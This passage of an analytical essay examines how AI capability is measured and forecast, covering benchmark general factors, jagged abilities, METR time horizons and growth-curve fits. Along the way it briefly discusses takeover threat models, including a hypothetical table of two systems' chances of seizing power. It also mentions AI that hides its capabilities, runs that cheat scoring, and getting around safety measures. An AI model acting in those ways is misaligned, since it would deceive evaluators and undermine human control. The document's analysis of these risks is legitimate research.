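Some readers objected by linking to papers that had found a general factor in language models, which one reader said was about twice as strong as the one in people. Others distrusted those results because the samples contained many slightly different versions of the same model, which would score alike. One commenter thought the post held AI to a stricter standard than human IQ, which also fails to predict every skill. GPT-4 had improved at many tasks at once, which is what a general factor would look like even if the particular abilities came as a surprise.

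The same commenter argued that a general factor would make isolated warnings less likely, because the more closely AI skills go together, the more likely it is that a system able to do one dangerous thing can also do the others it would need to take over the world. On this argument, someone who believes in a general factor should be less confident of a warning, whereas the post treats the two beliefs as a pair.

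This reply needs a qualification, because skills can be perfectly correlated and still arrive at different times. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used measure from the research group Epoch AI, helps to explain why. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

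score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a test of small cyberattacks has difficulty 140 and a test of the skills needed for a takeover has difficulty 160, both with a slope of 0.2, a model with capability 150 would score 88% on the first and 12% on the second. It could do serious but limited harm, even though a single number determines everything it can do.

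How much warning people get in such a world depends on the gap in difficulty and how fast capability rises. With a gap of 20 points, the takeover skills arrive a year after the cyberattacks if capability rises by 20 points a year, and three months after if it rises by 80. The commenter is right that a general factor doesn't guarantee a warning, but it does make the order of events predictable. If skills were independent, the more dangerous one might come first. Nobody knows the real difficulty of a takeover, so we can't use the formula to work out which situation we are in.

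### What the scores show

Researchers have much better data on the general factor now than in 2023. To measure it, they put models in the rows of a table and benchmarks in the columns, adjust the columns to a common scale, and find the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and a large sample, the best sum would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation. If one ability determined every score, the sum would capture all the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual figure for people taking mental tests.

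For AI the share is generally higher. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 and found 79% for 96 systems on twelve benchmarks, every pair of which was positively correlated. The last two studies drew on the same leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at only about half, using a more varied set of benchmarks that included video and computer use. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three separate abilities (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), although comprehension was still positively correlated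 with the other two.

Zhu's 96 systems included some models several times at different reasoning settings. These near-copies do not explain the result, because the general factor became stronger when Zhu kept only one version of each model.

The passage of time explains more of it. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, reading ability and running speed would be correlated among children aged five to fifteen, because the older ones are better at both. After adjusting for release date, Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's fell from 75% to 60% of the variation that benchmarks share, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no fall. A substantial general factor remained in both studies, so the 2023 post was wrong to deny that one exists, at least for benchmark scores.

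The factor may be weakening as companies specialise. When Krakauer analysed separate periods, the factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for the period after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. These models were especially good at hard mathematics and science but not at recalling facts. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so the factor had to explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores were. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the factor still explained more than 90%.

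It is less clear why the scores go together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the pattern partly to flawed benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers improve them together because customers want them all.

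Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world, where a model's skills depend on what its developer concentrates on, in a second, much weaker pattern it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were better at carrying out tasks on a computer than their general level would predict, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which did not by itself make the models exceptional at mathematics. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for later ones. joelbkr suggests in *Straight lines on graphs* that both explanations may be partly true, because initial training on vast amounts of text "lifts all boats", whereas later training improves the particular skills that a company pays for.

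The difference affects how alarming AI progress seems. In a deep world, a company that wants a better programmer may also get a better hacker and weapons designer without trying. In a contingent world, a dangerous skill is more likely to appear only when someone invests in it, which gives people more control over what AI can do. But an index made up of other skills could then miss the dangerous one.

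### Spikes and weak spots

Even if a general factor explains 75% or 90% of the variation in scores, a single system can still be much better at some tasks than others. Zhu tested this by using models' average score on all other benchmarks to predict their scores on benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tool use. The average explained 77% of the variation, a lot for one number, but the typical error was still almost half a standard deviation. A more detailed profile of each model raised the 77% to 81% with the best-fitting statistical methods, but methods based on decision trees predicted better from the simple average.

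AI developers often describe the unevenness as *jagged capability*, meaning that a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that seem easier. The roboticist Hans Moravec noted as early as 1988 that machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and much more for basic perception. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring jaggedness by how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.0 above the average of expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.0 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Averaging the two scores, which gives about 0.5, would make the model look slightly better than people at both.

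Morris and colleagues measure the spread with the standard deviation of these results, which they call the jaggedness index. It was 1.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Two tasks are far too few to show that AI's abilities in general are becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration.

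AI agents at OpenAI show the same unevenness in real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on how far the agents speed up its own research. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for serving models to users. Both are technical jobs in the same company, but someone who saw only the first would get a very different idea of how close AI is to replacing a researcher from someone who saw only the second. OpenAI also released its 372 mathematical results that October, and no single position on a line from mouse to Einstein fits all of this work.

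OpenAI also reports that, overall, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The increase shows that the agents are doing more on their own, but it doesn't measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The overall figure also doesn't show which parts of AI research still need people. Agents that are good at monitoring training runs still can't finish a project that depends on good serving code if they can't write that code.

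### The same average, a different danger

Two hypothetical AI systems have scores for four skills. Each score is the chance that the system gets through a stage requiring that skill, and the stages succeed or fail independently. Breaking into a computer network takes the first two skills. In this simplified picture, seizing power from people takes all four.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
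| Finding flaws in software | 60% | 95% |
| Writing code to exploit them | 60% | 90% |
| Persuading people | 60% | 30% |
| Keeping to a plan for weeks | 60% | 25% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Chance of breaking into a network | 36% | 86% |
| Chance of seizing power | 13% | 6% |

System B is more than twice as likely as System A to break in, because its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, while A's is 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%. But B is only half as likely to seize power, because it is weak at persuasion and planning. Someone worried about criminals with AI tools should therefore be more alarmed by B, and someone worried about AI escaping human control should be more alarmed by A, even though both systems have the same reading on the dial.

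Morris and colleagues warn that jagged AI systems could create a "Golem Problem", where a system has superhuman ability in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use it safely. They also acknowledge that such a system may need people to fill the gaps in its abilities, which arguably makes it less likely to escape control than a system with more even abilities.

To judge the danger, people need to know which skills a system is strong in and which of them a particular kind of harm requires. The average and the jaggedness index don't show this, even together. If System B's scores for the two hacking skills were swapped with the other two, its average and spread would stay the same, but its chance of breaking into a network would fall from 86% to 7.5%. One commenter on the 2023 post, who worked on testing AI, similarly proposed separate benchmarks for skills such as persuasion, bioweapons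 and getting around safety measures. The commenter recognised that this could also fail, for example if a system hid what it could do or crossed every important threshold at once, but thought such problems were either solvable or fairly unlikely.

A rise in the average is still informative about risk. If all of System A's scores rose from 60% to 80%, its chance of breaking in would rise from 36% to 64%, and its chance of seizing power from 13% to 41%. An attack that needs many skills becomes likely only when none of them is weak, so general progress can increase the risk much faster than it increases the average. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the general floor of ability as well as the spikes, and regard a rising floor as an early sign that dangerous spikes are more likely to follow.

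A rising score on a single index can therefore be a good reason to worry more, but a low score is a poor reason to feel safe from any particular harm. The score also leaves out what a system tends to do with its abilities and what people allow it to control. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that are not in the general one, so a model could become much better at hacking without its general score rising.

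## What follows from judging AI by its trajectory?

A score on a general or specialised index describes what AI can do at one moment. Judging AI by that level is snapshot reasoning. Many alarmed observers care more about how AI reached that level and where its path seems to lead. This trajectory reasoning can lead them to the opposite conclusion from the same observation.

In a 2025 debate on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, one participant recalled how two groups had reacted when language models emerged. Mainstream observers compared the models with adults and dismissed them for making the reasoning mistakes of a three-year-old. People on LessWrong were alarmed by the same mistakes because earlier programs had not even got that far. The participant thought outsiders did not know how hard ordinary language and common sense used to be for computers.

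The comparison with a child assumes part of its conclusion. We expect a three-year-old to become a competent adult because billions have, and language models have no such record. Another participant in the same debate also judged AI by its trajectory, but had become calmer. In 2022, because of GPT-3.5, this person could not imagine progress continuing without soon reaching superintelligence. Two and a half years later, they thought the technology was levelling off short of AGI, and dismissed the improvements since GPT-3.5 as "window dressing".

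### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure AI's trajectory comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes rating a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

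*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

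The AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs that cheated the scoring. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the one in Epoch AI's formula, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%, or h divided by 4^(1/β).

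*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.81. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Someone who needs near-perfect reliability could therefore find GPT-5 barely useful, while someone who can check its work could find it useful for two-hour tasks.

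A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which on such a chart means exponential growth. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks and got almost the same long-run figure, 196 days. But for models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones,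 so the recent trend depends considerably on which tasks METR includes.

### When models outrun the tasks

Horizons rose very quickly over the following year. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

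| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. Opus 4.6 could do almost everything in the set, so its estimate depended on a handful of long tasks. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times for long tasks are also less reliable, because METR's January set had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set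 are unreliable.

The chart spread alarm despite the noise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that the latest results had "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". METR had added Opus 4.6 to the chart five days earlier. It first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 in March after correcting a statistical mistake. The point that caused the panic was therefore one of the least certain on the chart, though even the bottom of its confidence interval was more than twice GPT-5's horizon.

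In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement. The exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but the models did worse on those that called for judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

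### Three curves through two points

Suppose that an AI system has a time horizon of 60 minutes today and that the best system a year ago had one of 18.3 minutes, which matches a doubling every seven months. Three simple curves fit both points exactly. One adds 41.7 minutes every year, one is an S-curve that levels off at four hours, and one keeps doubling.

| | A year ago | Today | In one year | In two years | In three years |
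|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 18.3 min | 60 min | 1.7 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| S-curve, four-hour ceiling | 18.3 min | 60 min | 2.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Exponential | 18.3 min | 60 min | 3.3 hours | 10.8 hours | 35 hours |

On the first two curves, AI in three years can do about half a day's work at a time, while on the third it can do most of a week's. Much of the alarm comes from which curve a person assumes, because two observers who agree on every measurement could still make forecasts that differ elevenfold, and they could not tell from the data who was right.

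More data would help distinguish the predictions, but slowly. After one year they range only from 1.7 to 3.3 hours, and a measurement as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6 could not tell them apart. After two years the exponential prediction clearly differs from the others, but by then it has passed ten hours, so anyone who waited for proof has lost much of the time they had to prepare.

An S-curve's forecast depends mostly on its ceiling. If the ceiling is 400 hours instead of four, an S-curve through the same two points reaches about 33 hours in three years, almost as much as the exponential. Every real growth process must level off eventually, but that is a reason for calm only if there is also reason to think the ceiling is low.

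A person can also be alarmed without being confident in the exponential. Under the expected-loss rule that divided Anna and Ben, a one in five chance of the third curve might justify costly precautions if week-long autonomy would be dangerous. Someone who thinks that level of ability is harmless, or expects institutions to adopt it slowly, could accept the exponential and stay calm.

### A fit with the turning point in the past

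In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on the 15 models that had each been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had argued that any inflection point, after which growth continues but slows, lay far in the future. The fitted curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

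An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons around June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, and 1 hour 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4 the month after. A curve that passed close to both would level off between three and four hours.

The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself. Measured in minutes, a curve that gave an early model ten minutes when it really managed a few seconds would have a squared error of about 100, while a curve that missed GPT-5 by only 15% would have one of more than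 400. Their fit therefore mainly describes the latest few models. They also acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to draw them.

They also built a second model, in which ability is the product of two parts, each following its own S-curve. The first is the base model's ability, which comes from training on large amounts of data. The second is reasoning, the skill of working through a problem at length before answering, which companies began training for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning, so on this account reasoning kept progress going after growth from the base model began to slow. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

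METR does not name Ge and colleagues, but it rejects S-curves in general because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. It adds that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. In the example above, the ceilings were four hours and 400 hours. This sensitivity makes any particular S-curve less credible, but it doesn't show that the exponential will continue. Ge and colleagues accept that it might. They presented their model as a plausible alternative to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

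Later models fit the S-curves much less well. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, exceeded the three-to-four-hour ceiling before the paper came out. The two-part forecast was supposed to match METR's seven-month exponential until July, but in May the early version of Mythos had reached at least 16 hours. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have given only about 5.6 hours by then.

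The same result counts against the original exponential. Extending the seven-month doubling trend to November 2026 gives about 10 hours, while a four-month doubling gives about 31. The reported work week is closer to 31 hours. Both sides' 2025 curves were too low, and the sceptics' was lower. Some of the gap from the seven-month trend may come from the switch to new tasks with estimated human times, but that probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference, especially since Mythos was already far above the trend on the older tasks.

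### Steady growth from a pile of S-curves

The idea behind the second forecast could still be right, even though both forecasts failed. Several technologies can each follow an S-curve while their combined effect grows steadily, if a new one starts as the old one levels off.

Suppose each breakthrough multiplies the time horizon by ten over two years and then stops contributing. If a new breakthrough begins every two years, the horizon grows a thousandfold in six years, doubling about every seven months. On a logarithmic chart, this growth looks much like a straight line. If no fourth breakthrough arrives, growth stops at the end of the sixth year, and no one could have predicted that from the first six years of data. Someone who extends the line is assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that breakthroughs will keep arriving.

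Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for a fixed number of technologies, k, whose S-curves have evenly spaced inflection points. Early on, all k technologies grow together, so their product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Once one passes its inflection point, only k − 1 still contribute much, and the exponential growth rate falls by about 1/k of its original value. The rate falls again at each later inflection point, and the product levels off after the last. With three technologies, the rate would fall to two-thirds of its original value, then one-third, then almost zero.

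This version would give some warning, because progress on the chart would slow before it stopped. So far it has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the latest update. In terms of the theorem, new technologies have been joining faster than old ones have faded.

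joelbkr, who works on the METR measurements, doubts that the rise of reasoning explains most of the acceleration. Companies increasingly train models on problems that a computer can check, and METR tests them on problems of the same kind. The progress would be real, but it would cover a narrowing share of all the things people do. Some of METR's harder tasks also let an agent check its score as often as it likes, which may suit machines better than people. Finally, there were only about 20 effective data points, too few to distinguish a real change from luck, though this becomes less convincing as more fast models arrive. He also considers what would happen if growth in computing power slowed, which would probably slow AI progress too, but now inclines to think that AI will reach remarkable milestones first.

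The most alarming trajectory is faster than any exponential. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Starting from a one-hour horizon, with a first doubling of seven months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon would reach about 116 hours after three years, instead of 35 with a constant doubling time. The same formula gives an infinite horizon after 70 months, so progress must stop following it before then, though possibly not before AI reaches a dangerous threshold.

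There is some evidence of this feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. A one-off doubling of speed would only make the exponential steeper. The runaway curve requires the speed-up itself to keep growing, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this.

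### Can someone always find a straight line?

With enough measures to choose from, people can probably find one that has risen in a straight line, and they will share that one. A commenter on joelbkr's post quotes Gordon Moore as saying that his law, which describes the growth of computer chips, had come to mean almost anything about semiconductors that made a straight line on semi-log paper. The logarithmic scale also makes trends look straighter, because an error of a factor of two looks like a small wobble on a chart that runs from seconds to days.

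This objection is stronger against a measure that someone picks after seeing the results. METR published the time horizon in March 2025, and models released since then could have fallen below the trend line. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might jump to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was little more than two, which he took as evidence against a sudden leap. So results on this measure can at least fall short of what people who expect fast progress predict.

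The choice of unit is harder to defend. Lewis (2026) found no scale with equal units for AI ability, and argues in the forum post *General capability* that words such as "exponential" and "hitting the wall" need such a scale to mean anything. If an AI system's ability is proportional to its horizon in hours, the METR data show explosive growth. If it is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, the same data show steady progress, with each doubling of the horizon adding the same amount of ability. The choice matters for claims that intelligence itself is exploding, but not for predicting when AI will be able to do a month's work unaided, because a month of work is the same threshold in either unit.

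Equal steps on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth was relatively easy to achieve. But growth did not slow when models passed through the harder range in 2025, so recent progress looks more impressive than the trend line suggests.

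Other sources of error affect the height of the line much more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. The result would change if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test whether it had.

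All this concerns tasks that a computer can grade, and ordinary work is less tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. It extrapolates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The larger horizons were converted from Epoch AI's general index, not measured by METR, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

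The 80% requirement also matters a great deal. OpenAI's figure of 46% success on tasks of two to four hours implies that its agents' horizon at 50% success is hours rather than minutes. Naam's warning that the METR chart overstates how reliably AI does real work is well supported. He also argues that real ability is growing much more slowly, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lagged well behind the extrapolations between June and October. The evidence for this is mixed. The 46% success rate was double the rate in March. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the horizon became 3.6 times as long in seven months, doubling about every four months, though part of the gain may come from a change in the tasks.

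joelbkr offers a way to reconcile a low level with a fast trend. His starting assumption is that AI's abilities differ greatly in level from one kind of work to another but improve at similar rates. On that assumption, being 40 times behind is a matter of five or six doublings, which at one every four months is about two years. If messy work improves more slowly, as Naam believes, the gap will widen and the METR chart will become a worse guide each year. METR's findings on judgement show that such work is behind now, but a single round of tests cannot reveal how fast it is catching up.

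### Smooth from inside, sudden from outside

Even steady progress may not feel gradual to the people it affects. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a victory was about a decade away. To most people, computers went straight from being unable to master Go to beating a champion.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what this meant in written conversations published in late 2021. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He said Go programs had improved so quickly because so little effort had gone into them before. Chess had attracted far more work, so he asked whether Yudkowsky would expect neural networks to have caused a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. If progress jumps when a field has been neglected, AI that can transform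 the economy should arrive more smoothly than AlphaGo did, because many companies will already be spending heavily to build it.

Yudkowsky objected that a smooth trend is of little use unless people know how it relates to the events they care about. Researchers could predict fairly well how a language model's error in guessing the next word would fall with more training, but not which abilities would appear. He regarded it as a kind of shell game when people responded to surprising abilities by pointing to a different quantity that had changed smoothly, then told everyone to expect the next important ability to arrive gradually.

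People who see steady progress and people who see a sudden jump can both be right about the same program. Under Go's rating system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of games, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. Suppose a program gains 200 points every year. Its developers see four years of steady improvement as it moves from 400 points below the champion to 400 above. Over the same period, its chance of beating the champion in a best-of-five match rises from less than 1% to more than 99%. Someone who hears about Go only when a champion loses will think the program improved suddenly.

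Smooth progress therefore reassures mainly people who can see the curve and know where on it the danger lies. It has not reassured Christiano, who by 2026 thought an AI takeover was possible within a year. Even smooth progress can be too fast for governments to respond to.

Outsiders also have fewer data points. DeepMind beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 but did not announce it until January, so the public had less than two months to get used to the idea before the match with Lee. The same problem affects the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence,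 and outsiders cannot check whether progress is accelerating.

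## Do people misjudge fast growth?

Most people underestimate how large a quantity will become when it grows by a constant proportion, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. If this bias applies to AI, outsiders who had all of METR's evidence and knew exactly how fast the technology was improving could still expect far too little of it.

### Continuing a series by intuition

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published a classic experiment in which people extended growing series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the result in a formula. When a quantity grows as y = e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x is time, people continue it as if it were

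y = (α × e^(βb))^x

Here β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account, and α is a multiplier that differs between people but is usually 1 or a little more. Someone with a value of 1 for both would extrapolate perfectly. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

One of Timmers and Wagenaar's example series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. At the same rate, it reaches 22,026 in 1980. Someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 would multiply 148 by about 1.22 for each of the five remaining years and answer 403, less than 2% of the correct figure. If the same person were told that AI's time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, they would expect it to be about two hours in three years. The correct figure is 35 hours, and even a straight line through the last two yearly results gives about three.

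*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that seeing more of a series does not help people extend it. People seem to multiply, but by too small a factor. Expressing growth as a decline helps a good deal, for example by describing population growth as a fall in the number of square miles per person. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave falling series to students in Utrecht, the typical student took more than half of the growth rate into account, and the best quarter answered correctly.

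In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) warns that one influential study of how people extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed, even though researchers increasingly cite it. Several later teams found the same pattern with different methods, so the general finding does not depend on any one experiment.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports one of the clearest of these experiments, run in March 2020 while Switzerland's schools and non-essential shops were closed. The 459 students who took part, none of them in science or engineering, read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to estimate the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a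 million. They were asked not to use calculators.

| Description of growth | Median guess: cases after 30 days | Share who underestimated growth | Median guess: days until a million cases | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every three days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 | 21% |
| *Correct answer* | *about 1 million* | | *30* | |

The median student was wrong by a factor of more than 60 on one version of the problem and exactly right on another. Knowing about the bias did not protect students from it. They also misjudged how much slowing the disease would help. Measures that cut daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median student who saw growth rates estimated 8,600.

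### From wrong estimates to wrong decisions

Errors of this kind appear to affect how people manage their money. Someone who puts $1,000 into an account that pays 7% a year will have about $7,600 after 30 years, but a person who forgets that interest earns interest will expect $3,100 and see less reason to save. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. This correlation doesn't show whether correcting the bias would change anyone's behaviour.

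Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US Covid-19 cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average. Conservatives made both errors to a greater degree than liberals, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump playing down the virus.

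In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the real curve more closely than those of participants who had not read the explanation, and they supported social distancing more. In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Participants who first had to make four intermediate guesses, one for every three days, gave final estimates 173% higher than those of participants who forecast only the final number. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more.

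The effect on policy views was less certain than the effect on estimates. If the instructions had made no difference to support, chance would still have produced gaps as large as those in the two studies about one time in 50 and one time in 40. A replication with politics students, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, likewise found that teaching reduced the bias and raised approval of the measures. So there is fairly good evidence that helping people with the arithmetic of a virus's spread makes them more willing to act.

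### Does the bias explain calm about AI?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called "our inability to understand the exponential function" humanity's greatest shortcoming, and suggests that people may also misjudge the growth of AI. But the paper did not test whether people make this mistake about AI, and neither did the experiments on number series, savings and infections, so using the bias to explain calm about AI is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the bias has appeared in so many settings, but three differences between AI and a virus weaken it.

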